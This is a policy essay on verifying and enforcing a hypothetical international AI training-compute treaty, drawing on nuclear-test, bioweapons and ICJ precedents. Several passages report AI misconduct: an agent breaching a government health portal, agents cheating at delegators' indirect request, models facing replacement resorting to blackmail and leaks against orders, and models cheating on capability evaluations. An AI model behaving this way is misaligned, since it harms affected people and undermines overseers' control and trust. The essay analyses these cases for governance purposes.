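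The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is a good test of the managerial view, because its text was clear and governments had years to prepare. A statistical comparison of its parties found no sign that those with greater political capacity complied better. Norway, normally a leader on air pollution, missed its 2010 target for nitrogen oxides by a wide margin. *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* (Tveit 2018) found little support for the managerial explanations in Norway's case. But Norway did not behave as if it had calculated that cheating was worthwhile either, since it introduced a tax on the emissions in 2007, though too late to meet the deadline.

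Researchers can run these tests because pollution and EU law produce many breaches and regular data. Security treaties have few parties and few known breaches, and the worst violators hide what they do.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official documents. Soon after signing, it expanded its weapons programme under cover of Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

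In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Only the Security Council could investigate a complaint, and the Soviet Union could veto its action. The Soviet story held up fairly well until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits to several sites in 1991, where their hosts still denied making weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the weapons programme in 1992.

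None of the managerial explanations fits. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, which gave the programme some cover, but making tons of anthrax for bombs is not protective research. Stopping would have cost less than continuing, and 20 years was enough time to do it. The enforcement view explains the case easily, because the Soviet Union was unlikely to be caught and faced no fixed penalty.

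Chayes and Chayes wrote in 1993 that, apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet violations the United States alleged each year were all open to argument. Those allegations included the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Yeltsin had already confirmed. Governments work hardest to conceal deliberate breaches, so such breaches are bound to look rarer than they are.

But one part of the story supports the managerial side. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too. Inspections in both countries might have removed one of their reasons for continuing.

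### Matching the procedure to the breach

An AI treaty would have to deal with both mistaken and deliberate breaches, and a state that suspected a breach would often not know at first which kind it was facing.

An unreported run by a company best fits the managerial account, and a compliance committee should handle it first. The tanker case suggests giving that committee a rule it can check easily and a penalty that reaches the company. The treaty could require large data centres to hold a certificate showing that they have working meters, and chip suppliers and cloud companies in every member state would refuse to serve a developer without one. If the government protected the company, the case should go to the council as a suspected choice by the state.

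If the parties dispute what "training" means, someone has to interpret the treaty. Arbitrators or the Court can do this where the parties accept them, and a private commission can where they do not. If A relied on a reasonable reading, it should not face a penalty for the finished run, but it should keep the model locked up until the question is answered. A should be able to use this excuse only once, and not at all if it kept its reading secret, as the Pentagon did, when it could have asked the other parties before starting.

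Neither theory accounts for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, that breaks the rules contrary to its instructions. In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Presumably the US government had not ordered this. If a treaty had made governments responsible for such intrusions, the United States could have been in breach without choosing to be. Weak control over software is a kind of incapacity, so such cases should start in the incident channel and then go to the compliance committee. The company should have to stop the agent, preserve its logs and instructions, and let experts from other parties read them.

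Those records matter because a state could easily blame a deliberate breach on its AI agent. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article published by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that outsiders would struggle to tell an order from an agent's own initiative and might assume the state ordered the breach. It also argues that agents could make deliberate breaches easier, because an agent may carry out an order that an official would refuse, is less likely to leak, and has no career or freedom to lose. The article cites experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines found ways to get them to cheat without explicitly telling them to, and the machines went along with such requests much more often than human agents did. After a second similar incident, the state should have to show that it did not want the result.

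A covert state project calls for the council, a challenge inspection and penalties that take effect without a further vote. Offering help would only tell A that B had noticed something. Inspectors also need to know where to look. In the Soviet case a defector told them, so a clause protecting whistleblowers might do more than any other to expose such a project.

### Agents built to obey treaties

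*Treaty-Following AI* also proposes that states prevent some breaches by deploying agents that follow their instructions loyally but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. The idea extends an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and others for agents that obey domestic law. The agents would interpret the treaty itself under the general rules in the *Vienna Convention*, or under special rules with a tribunal to settle doubts. The article argues that international law should attribute the agents' actions to the state that deployed them, so that its government could not disown them.

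This would work best against breaches that no government intended, such as an agent hacking a foreign network because it judged that its own country would benefit. It could also stop an official from ordering a violation without the government's knowledge. If A's state laboratory used such an agent to schedule its computing, the agent could refuse to start a job that would take the total above 10^24 FLOP. But the agent would have to know the total, and if a developer split the work between two sites, each site's agent might know about only half of it.

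The agent would also have to decide whether generating synthetic data counts as training. If A had chosen the agent's interpretation in advance, the agent's refusals would only enforce A's side of the argument. An agent that stopped and referred the question to the treaty's tribunal would be more useful, because the two governments would have the dispute before the run rather than after it.

Several kinds of breach would remain. The proposal covers agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, so it would not address a commercial developer's unreported run. Attackers can hijack agents with false instructions. The technology is also unproven. In tests, leading models facing replacement have resorted to blackmail and leaks, often despite direct orders not to.

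A government planning a secret run would use people or ordinary agents rather than treaty-following ones. The article suggests that treaty-following agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but B would have to verify which agents A was using in its most sensitive buildings. If A were willing to allow that, it could let B's inspectors read the computing logs instead.

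## Can experts settle a dispute over AI evidence?

Letting B's inspectors read A's computing logs would end the dispute only if both governments accepted the inspectors' conclusions. Whether they would depends partly on the question in dispute. Experts may disagree about how much computing a state used, which legal category the work belongs to, or who was responsible for it.

Experts are most likely to settle disputes over amounts, because there is a true figure and better instruments bring estimates closer to it. Disputes over categories are harder to settle. In the whaling case, scientists could explain how Japan chose its sample sizes, but judges had to decide whether the programme was scientific research. Disputes over responsibility are usually harder still, because evidence that an event happened seldom shows who ordered it. OPCW inspectors confirmed chemical attacks in Syria for four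 years before member governments authorised them to name the attacker.

Even a dispute about a quantity can last for years. The closest precedent for a cap on AI training is a cap on the size of nuclear tests, and the United States spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it.

### Reading Soviet tests with a Nevada formula

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

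American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the country. They averaged the readings into a magnitude, then converted it into kilotons with a formula fitted to earlier explosions, mostly in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, explains why this method overestimated Soviet tests. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits the energy well, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there.

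After the Cold War, Russian and American seismologists pooled their data. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a formula for each site, where m is the magnitude and W the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 0.86 log W + 3.87

Kazakhstan: m = 0.77 log W + 4.45

Suppose a Soviet test produces a magnitude of 6.1. With the Kazakhstan formula, log W is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.77, or 2.14, so the yield is 139 kilotons, which is legal. With the Nevada formula, log W is (6.1 − 3.87) / 0.86, or 2.59, so the yield is 392 kilotons, more than two and a half times the limit. The second figure is also well outside the formula's range, since both formulas apply only to tests below 150 kilotons.

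American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). Even so, after the Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests began reporting in 1976 that Soviet yields were well over the limit, the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow.

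The unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting. It recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. In the example above, half the correction would lower the estimate from 392 kilotons to about 233, which still looks like a clear violation. The actual American formula was secret, so this is only an illustration. The panel had built a policy preference for caution into a measurement, and anyone who saw only the yields could not tell how much that preference had affected them.

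Van der Vink and Paine blame this decision for the accusations of "likely" Soviet violations that the United States repeated from 1981 to 1990. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) had also traced the false accusations to geology. Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, had in effect done the same when it told the Senate in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

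### What an error of "a factor of two" means

Officials described the uncertainty in these estimates as a factor of two, meaning that if a bomb yields 150 kilotons, 95 out of 100 measurements will fall between 75 and 300. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have yielded 300, and others assumed the Soviet Union could use the whole range to cheat.

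A government planning to cheat could not count on its tests looking legal. A 300-kiloton test has only a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 kilotons or less, and the chance that two such tests would both do so is 1 in 1,600. For a 200-kiloton test the chance is about 1 in 5, but the chance that five in a row would all look legal is about 1 in 2,600. These odds assume that the errors are random. If the formula is wrong, every reading will be off in the same direction, and repeating the measurement does not help.

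Random error can also make an honest state look guilty. A country that tests exactly at the limit will seem to exceed it about half the time. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. It found roughly as many American tests above the limit when analysts measured them the same way.

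Analysts can reduce random error by combining independent methods. If each of n methods has an error factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n, so three methods with a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought newer seismic methods could already achieve a factor of about 1.5 at the Soviet site. It expected a factor of 1.3 if analysts could calibrate the formula with a few test explosions of known size.

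### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The administration claimed an error factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb shifts the result by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also needs the host country's cooperation, so it cannot detect a secret test.

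In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a bomb at its own test site while the other measured the yield. American cable measurements put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. Readings from distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of evidence Washington had been dismissing, put it at 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The State Department said the test had complied, which was probably right because the excess was within the cable method's margin of error. But it had not given Soviet tests with similar readings the same benefit of the doubt.

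The results from Kazakhstan were less embarrassing. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) cites press reports that American instruments gave 115 kilotons and Soviet ones 122. Sykes's own seismic calibration, based on explosions in other parts of the world, agreed with both. The two governments kept the official data secret, so outside scientists had to rely on press reports.

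In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the Soviet tests likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some had been too large. A new protocol that year let each side measure the other's tests seismically and on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and required both sides to share geological data, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Senate then approved the treaty unanimously. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, before the protocol took effect, so the Americans never used the new rights on a Soviet explosion.

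By 1991 Sykes could show that the Soviet tests since 1976 were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Five of his estimates were still above it, the highest at 170 kilotons, but all were within the margin of error. He could not rule out an excess of 10 percent or less. The negotiators had already agreed, in what people called the "whoops" clause, to tolerate one or two slight, unintended excesses a year.

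Better measurements made it possible to drop the accusation, but politics probably decided when that happened. The 1974 terms required the two countries to exchange the yields of two past explosions from each distinct testing area once they ratified the treaty. Some senators would not approve the treaty because they doubted the measurements, which the exchange would have improved. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988. A year earlier, the White House had rejected a proposal from members of Congress to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that it had no data from there. Van der Vink and Paine think opponents of a complete test ban wanted the argument to continue. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues for that reason.

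### The evidence an AI treaty would produce

Baker and colleagues (2025) and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describe evidence that could take the place of seismic readings in a dispute about computing.

| Evidence | What it shows | Error or gap | How A could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What A claims to have trained, where, and with how much computing | Depends on the honesty of A's ministry and developers | A used a reasonable reading of the form |
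| Chip registers | How many chips A has, and so the most computing it could do | Smuggled chips are missing, and a count does not show what chips were doing | Some chips were broken, idle or sold |
| Logs | Which jobs ran on which chips, and when | A's own systems write them, and current chips are not secure enough to guarantee them | A fault deleted some files, and others contain trade secrets |
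| Re-running samples | Whether a declared job really produces the result A claims | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, and A could write code to fool the check | Results differ slightly between machines |
| Inspections | The chips, cables and meters on the day | Say little about a run that has ended | The inspectors came to steal designs |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites, secret orders and unusual power use | Other governments cannot easily check the source | B invented it |

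Declarations matter because outsiders know little about training runs. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates of training compute for only some well-known models. Their draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, so the register would have to include quite small companies.

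Physical inspections could start immediately, but most of the technical methods would take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart were most hopeful about a tamper-resistant secure processor beside each AI chip that would save snapshots of the chip's memory. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Inspectors could combine several kinds of evidence by adding up A's declared jobs and checking whether its chips had enough time left for a forbidden run. They would need to know how much computing a chip actually does in an hour, which is usually well below its maximum. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation, the share of the maximum a chip achieves, as an unsolved problem. An AI treaty could repeat the Nevada mistake when inspectors estimate this share.

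Suppose A has 2,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and B knows from power readings that they were busy for 20 days. In that time the chips could have performed at most about 3.5 x 10^24 FLOP. B's own developers typically reach 40 percent of the maximum when they train models, so B estimates that A used 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP.

But generating text often uses a smaller share of a chip's capacity than training does, because the chip spends more time waiting for data from its memory. If A trained for 11.6 days at 40 percent, it used 8 x 10^23 FLOP, as it declared. If it then generated data for 8.4 days at 10 percent, it used only about 1.5 x 10^23 more. The total of 9.5 x 10^23 is under the cap whether or not generating data counts as training. These percentages are invented, but B could make this kind of mistake even if its satellites and sensors were perfectly accurate. A might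 even have accepted B's total before checking its own logs.

### Telling training from data generation

Experts can help with one part of the category dispute by working out what the chips were physically doing. When a developer trains a large model, its chips constantly exchange large amounts of data to update the model together. Chips generating text exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent forbidden training. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry generated text but would be too slow for the updates a large training run needs. If A had generated its data on such a cluster, its explanation would be much easier to believe.

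Power readings are weaker evidence because a state could run its chips in a way that disguised training as other work. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors would do better if they could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of work looked like at that site.

No instrument can show whether data generation should count towards the cap. Nuclear negotiators avoided a similar problem in 1976 by writing a companion treaty on "peaceful" explosions, such as those for digging canals. It set the same limit of 150 kilotons for a single explosion, so neither side could gain by calling a weapons test an excavation. The 1990 protocol adds together the yields of all explosions set off within a tenth of a second inside a circle two kilometres across. An AI treaty could likewise count data generation in full and add together related jobs at different sites, so that inspectors would only have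 to measure a total.

### Why capability tests are harder

Some proposals would limit what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. Experts would then have to agree on what a model can do, and METR, an American research organisation, has shown how difficult this is. METR measures a model's time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. It warned that the figures were not robust.

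The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, whereas the Nevada formula misjudged the Alaskan bomb by a factor of less than four. If a treaty banned the release of models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal on one figure and illegal on the other two. Further testing would not necessarily help, because the evaluators must first decide how to count cheating. If the negotiators worried about a model that reaches its goal by breaking rules, the highest figure would be the relevant one, because cheating would be part of the danger. If they wanted to know how much engineering work the model could do without cheating, they would need the lowest.

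B would also need to know that A had submitted the right model. Some chips have a sealed area that can run only code both sides have approved, and this could show that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could keep out a determined government.

A's evaluators might also not try very hard. A model often does much better with good tools and instructions, so a poor score may only mean that the testers were careless or wanted that result. A training total, by contrast, is fixed when the run ends. For now, a high score would be a better reason for an inspection than for a finding of breach.

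### Four designs for an expert body

| Design | Who appoints the experts | Access to secrets | If the experts disagree | Do the findings bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | The parties, for fixed terms | Members see confidential data under the treaty's rules | Majority and minority estimates | Usually advice only |
| Neutral expert | The disputing states, or an outsider if they cannot agree | One person sees everything and reports only the result | Does not arise | Yes, on the measurement |
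| Joint experiment | Each side sends its own team | Low, if the test job uses public code | Both sets of readings | Only if the parties agree to adopt the result |
| Measurement rules agreed in advance | Negotiators and their engineers | None | They argue before anyone knows who will benefit | Yes, as part of the treaty |

A standing panel is ready when a dispute starts and gains experience with each case. Its members may still think like their governments, as the Air Force's panel did when it halved the correction. An AI panel should therefore publish its best estimate and its margin of error separately, and let the council decide how cautious to be. It should also publish dissents. If most members put A's run at 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP and two put it at 9.5 x 10^23, the dissents could show governments that the whole disagreement was about utilisation.

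A single neutral expert can give one answer that binds both sides, as the engineer in the Indus dispute over Baglihar did. But a government then has only one person to discredit. Chemical weapons inspectors reduce this risk by sending samples to at least two laboratories. Two teams could similarly analyse A's logs without seeing each other's work.

For AI, a joint experiment would take little computing time. At 40 percent utilisation, A's 2,000 chips could complete a training job of 10^23 FLOP in about a day and a half. B's engineers would run a job of known size at A's site and see what their meters and satellites recorded. They would then do the same with a data-generation job, and A's engineers would run both tests at B's site. The tests would put a developer's secrets at little risk because they would not need its code. Under the 1974 treaty, the exchange of calibration data had to wait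 for ratification, which cost the two countries more than a decade. An AI treaty should require these tests to start as soon as governments sign it.

The parties need a way to change the rules they agree in advance. In the late 1950s, American scientists based their first formula for underground tests on some chemical explosions and a single nuclear one. Later tests suggested that the formula was wrong, and the dispute over which formula to use helped to end the first talks on a complete test ban. AI hardware changes quickly, so a technical committee should update the conversion factors every year.

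The rules also need a margin of error. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let AI developers estimate their training compute either from chips, time and utilisation or from the size of the model and its data, as long as they think the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. Thirty percent below 1.4 x 10^24 is 9.8 x 10^23, so with that margin A would fall just under the limit.

The hardest choice is whether the experts' findings should be binding. Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, technical staff analyse the data but member states make the final judgement on any suspicious event. An AI treaty could go further by making the experts' figures binding, but not the conclusion that a state broke the treaty. A great power might accept this more easily than a binding finding of breach, since it would keep its say over the consequences.

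No existing body could do this work. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. But their job is to summarise existing research on non-military AI in annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They have no authority to enter a data centre, see a government's secrets or say whether a state has kept an agreement. They could still be useful before a treaty exists, for instance by assessing how accurately anyone can estimate training compute.

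### Measuring A's run

B's estimate of 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP is 1.4 times the cap, so B can be 95 percent confident that A went over only if the estimate's error factor is below 1.4. With a factor of two, the true total could be anywhere from 7 x 10^23 to 2.8 x 10^24. With a factor of 1.3, the lowest plausible total is 1.08 x 10^24, so A has exceeded the cap if data generation counts.

The experts would start with the calibration jobs to replace B's 40 percent with a measured figure for each kind of work. They would then count A's computing in a second way that does not depend on utilisation. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. If A's model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, the training took 8 x 10^23 FLOP, as A declared. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter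 for each token, so 3 trillion generated tokens would account for another 6 x 10^23 FLOP. If each of the two counts had an error factor of 1.5 and their errors were independent, combining them would reduce the factor to about 1.33, which is just good enough.

Next they would check whether more than a third of the extra computing had gone into adjusting the new model, which would break the cap however it is read. The experts could pick ten pieces of the work that A says was data generation, at random and weighted by how much computing each used, and re-run them on a cluster that both sides trust. If a third of that work was really training, the chance of all ten being genuine is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 percent. This works only if A cannot rewrite its logs or prepare code that passes the check. Baker and colleagues consider the problem of prepared code unsolved, so the experts would also want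 records of the traffic between the chips.

A might still reject the result. In 1988 the Reagan administration's witnesses told a House committee that the Office of Technology Assessment's study was "flawed". The committee asked for technical evidence and received none, and its chairman complained about this in a foreword to the published hearing. An AI treaty could require such evidence. A would have ten days to object, and its objection would have to include its data and its own calculation. If it sent neither, the experts' number would stand.

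## Can a procedure finish before a breach does its harm?

Ten days for A to object to the experts' figure would be quick for a treaty procedure. But if B is right that A trained on its 2,000 chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed, A passed the cap of 10^24 FLOP after about two weeks. Most of the bodies that A and B might turn to have needed months or years to reach a final decision.

### Time on paper and time taken

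| Procedure | Time limit on paper | Time taken in practice |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, judgment | None | 15 months in a fast case, nearly 4 years over whaling, 7 years for Ukraine's 2017 case against Russia |
| International Court of Justice, interim order | None, but requests take priority over other cases | 18 days for Ukraine in 2022, 27 for Mexico in 2003, 28 for South Africa in 2023–24 |
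| Law of the sea arbitration | None for the award | 3.5 years over the South China Sea; a month for the interim order on the *Arctic Sunrise* |
| World Trade Organization | Panel report normally in 6 months, at most 9 | 15 years from complaint to permission to retaliate over Airbus |
| American–Soviet commission | None; at least two sessions a year | 6 years over the Krasnoyarsk radar |
| Montreal Protocol committee | Up to 6 months for a complaint to reach it; normally two meetings a year | 7 months from Russia's report on itself to the first decision, about 7 years until the parties confirmed that it complied |
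| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days to answer a question, 12 hours to stop an inspection, none for a finding | No challenge inspection so far; 4 years from the attacks at Al-Lataminah to Syria's suspension |
| International Atomic Energy Agency Board | None | Under 2 months for North Korea, 3 years for Iran |
| Iran nuclear deal | 35 days, then 30 at the Security Council | 31 days for the last stage in 2025, over five years after the Europeans opened the dispute |
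| Scher and colleagues' draft | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify, none for the Council | Untested |

The fast judgment in the first row came in Mexico's case against the United States over Mexicans sentenced to death. It took less than 15 months, as the international lawyer Alain Pellet points out. The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar is closer to the slow end of the range. The Court issued its interim order in January 2020, and the hearings on the merits ended on 29 January 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2026).

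The parties cause some of the delay. Donoghue (2022), then the Court's president, said in her speech *A view of the International Court of Justice from within* that both sides often ask for up to a year to prepare a written argument. Even applicants, who supposedly want a quick result, commonly favour a second round of written arguments. After the hearing, the judges need about six more months, because each writes a detailed note on the case and the full Court then goes through two drafts of the judgment paragraph by paragraph. Donoghue thought this care was worth the time.

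The Court also has a long queue. It delivered four judgments in 2024 and had 26 cases pending in April 2025, according to United Nations budget papers. At that rate, the pending cases would take more than six years to decide unless states withdrew some. Even at the EU's top court, which member states cannot avoid, proceedings lasted 16.7 months on average in 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Better management might shorten a lawsuit, but it would not reduce it to two weeks.

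Interim orders come closer to the speed of a training run. Opinio Juris' *I Did the Math! (Provisional Measures and the ICJ)* (2022) found, in a quick count of recent cases, that the Court held its hearing between 7 and 54 days after the request, most often after 25 to 30. The seven-day case concerned a man facing execution. *How Urgent is Urgent?*, Gapsa's statistical study of these proceedings, concludes that their timing is unpredictable, so B could not plan around it.

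### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 chip performs at most 989 x 10^12 FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft treaty uses as its yardstick. Sixteen of them would need 10^24 / (16 x 989 x 10^12) seconds, or about two years, to reach the cap. Real runs are slower, so the table uses the 40 percent utilisation that B assumed for A. Its last column shows how much computing each cluster could do in six and a half days, the longest that A could take to answer B under the draft.

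| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the theoretical peak | Time at 40 percent | Computing done in 6.5 days at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 years | 0.4 percent of the cap |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days | 22 percent of the cap |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 days | 2.2 times the cap |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 7 hours | 22 times the cap |

The bottom row understates how long a cheat would need, because a developer would struggle to make 100,000 chips work together efficiently on such a small run. The peak column is more realistic than it looks. Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years for 16 chips, but they assume 50 percent utilisation and a less precise 8-bit format, in which a chip works twice as fast. A developer training that way would take about as long as the peak column shows.

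At 40 percent, a cluster of about 4,500 chips would reach the cap in six and a half days. It would cost about $140 million at 2025 prices, which a large company could afford. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily but are unsure about one with 1,000, so the smallest cluster that could reach the cap before the clarification period ends might also go undetected.

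Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the treaty's restrictions on research failed to stop that trend, after one year 1,500 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same six and a half days, and after two years 500 chips could. The negotiators would have to lower the cap and shorten the deadline regularly.

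The clarification period suits some breaches much better than others:

- A missing chip register or an unreported shipment leaves plenty of time. The draft requires registers every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.
- A hidden cluster of 500 chips would need nearly two months to reach the cap. Five days is short enough, provided that somebody finds the cluster early.
- A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would finish in less than six days, so A could send its answer when the run was over.
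- A state that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips could finish within a day. B would know what was happening and would have no use for a clarification.
- Publishing a finished model takes minutes.

B also has to notice the run before any of these periods can start. In A's case, B would have had to complain by the eighth day to get an answer before its own estimate passed the cap.

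### Moving the dispute to before the run

A state that wants to train in secret has to obtain, house and power chips, which takes much longer than the training run itself. The draft treaty would require monitoring of chip factories and approval for every transfer, so B could complain while A was still collecting hardware. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the existing large data centres in days or weeks.

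A state that already has the chips can skip this stage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence may make the time to "breakout" (a rush to build superintelligence before others can intervene) too short. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the use of today's AI. Scher and Thiergart write that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Until the technical methods for checking chips are ready, early warning depends largely on inspectors at the sites.

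Advance approval is the stronger safeguard for declared sites. Since inspectors from both powers must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, a disagreement about synthetic data could delay the start. A would also need to agree in advance on the small changes it might make during training, and the technical body could ask for saved copies of the unfinished model. If settling the disagreement took three weeks, A would have to wait. B could exploit this by withholding approval from A's lawful projects, so the treaty should require B to give written reasons within about ten days and send them to a neutral expert.

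### Designs for an interim pause

If a dispute arises during the run, the treaty can pause the run while a slower body decides. The simplest design is an automatic standstill, under which a complaint stops the run before anyone rules on it. The draft has a limited version, in which a party that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and may resume only with the technical body's approval. But A can keep going by claiming that it has discovered nothing. If B's complaint triggered the halt instead, A would lose that excuse, but B could stop A's runs whenever it liked.

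Letting the technical body order a pause avoids giving that power to a rival. The body's staff may already be on site, and they can act within hours. The draft allows a pause only for worrying capabilities or behaviour, and negotiators should add a suspected breach of the cap as a second ground. They should also replace each great power's veto with a rule that the order stands unless both powers reject it.

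Temporary emergency rules would deal with unclear wording. The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting poses a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A small extension of this power would let the Director-General count data generation towards the cap for 30 days without accusing A of anything, but every other developer would have to follow the rule too. It is also unclear whether a Council member could veto the rule during the 30 days.

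Judges could also issue interim orders, as the Hamburg tribunal did over the *Arctic Sunrise* before the arbitrators were in place. An AI treaty could keep one judge on call to order pauses.

The International Court of Justice would be a less certain source of help. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) found that the Court has granted fewer requests in full and more in part since its orders became binding in 2001. The Court has been noticeably stricter in disputes without armed hostilities or an imminent threat to human life, and judges might well put a dispute over a training run in that group. *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians in Gaza*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, analyzed 49 earlier requests and also found the Court less willing to act when the applicant wanted a military operation stopped.

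An interim order does not guarantee a pause either. In 1999, one day after Germany asked, the International Court of Justice told the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, and Arizona executed him that same day. Publicity may help a little. Under Court rules in force from February 2026, the public can read states' reports on how they are carrying out interim orders, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026). A tribunal for AI could ask for such reports weekly, with attached computing logs that only inspectors could see.

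### What a false accusation costs

Anyone who orders a pause must do so before the facts are clear. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, an article on the International Court of Justice, notes that states increasingly ask the Court to intervene when the facts are disputed and the evidence is incomplete. B's estimate could be as wrong as the American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests were, and A might be well below the cap.

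A pause does less damage to a training run than to most projects, because a developer can save the unfinished model and continue from the same point later. The chips can do permitted work in the meantime. At 2025 prices, A's 2,000 chips cost about $62 million. If they last four years, each idle day costs about $43,000, so leaving them all idle for a 30-day pause would waste about $1.3 million, plus the cost of staff and buildings. With 100,000 chips, the same pause would waste about $64 million, and a company racing its competitors might lose much more from the delay.

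Let p be the chance that the accusation is right, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of halting lawful work if it is not. The pause is worth ordering if p x H is greater than (1 − p) x C, or equivalently if p exceeds C / (C + H). With C at $1.3 million and H at only $100 million, a 1.3 percent chance is enough. Nearly any suspicion would pass this test, which makes pauses easy to justify but also easy to abuse, since B benefits when A's developers stop work.

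The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would not prevent such abuse. If each request also paused a run for six and a half days, B could keep a cluster idle for 130 days a year. Arbitration offers a better model, since tribunals may require a party to provide security in connection with interim measures, as the law firm Aceris Law explains. An AI treaty could make B deposit the cost of the pause and lose the money if the logs show that A complied. A great power would hardly notice losing $1.3 million, though. It would be more reluctant to request a pause if it had to idle as many of its own chips for as long as A's, but it would still do so if it were seriously worried.

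### What a later ruling cannot undo

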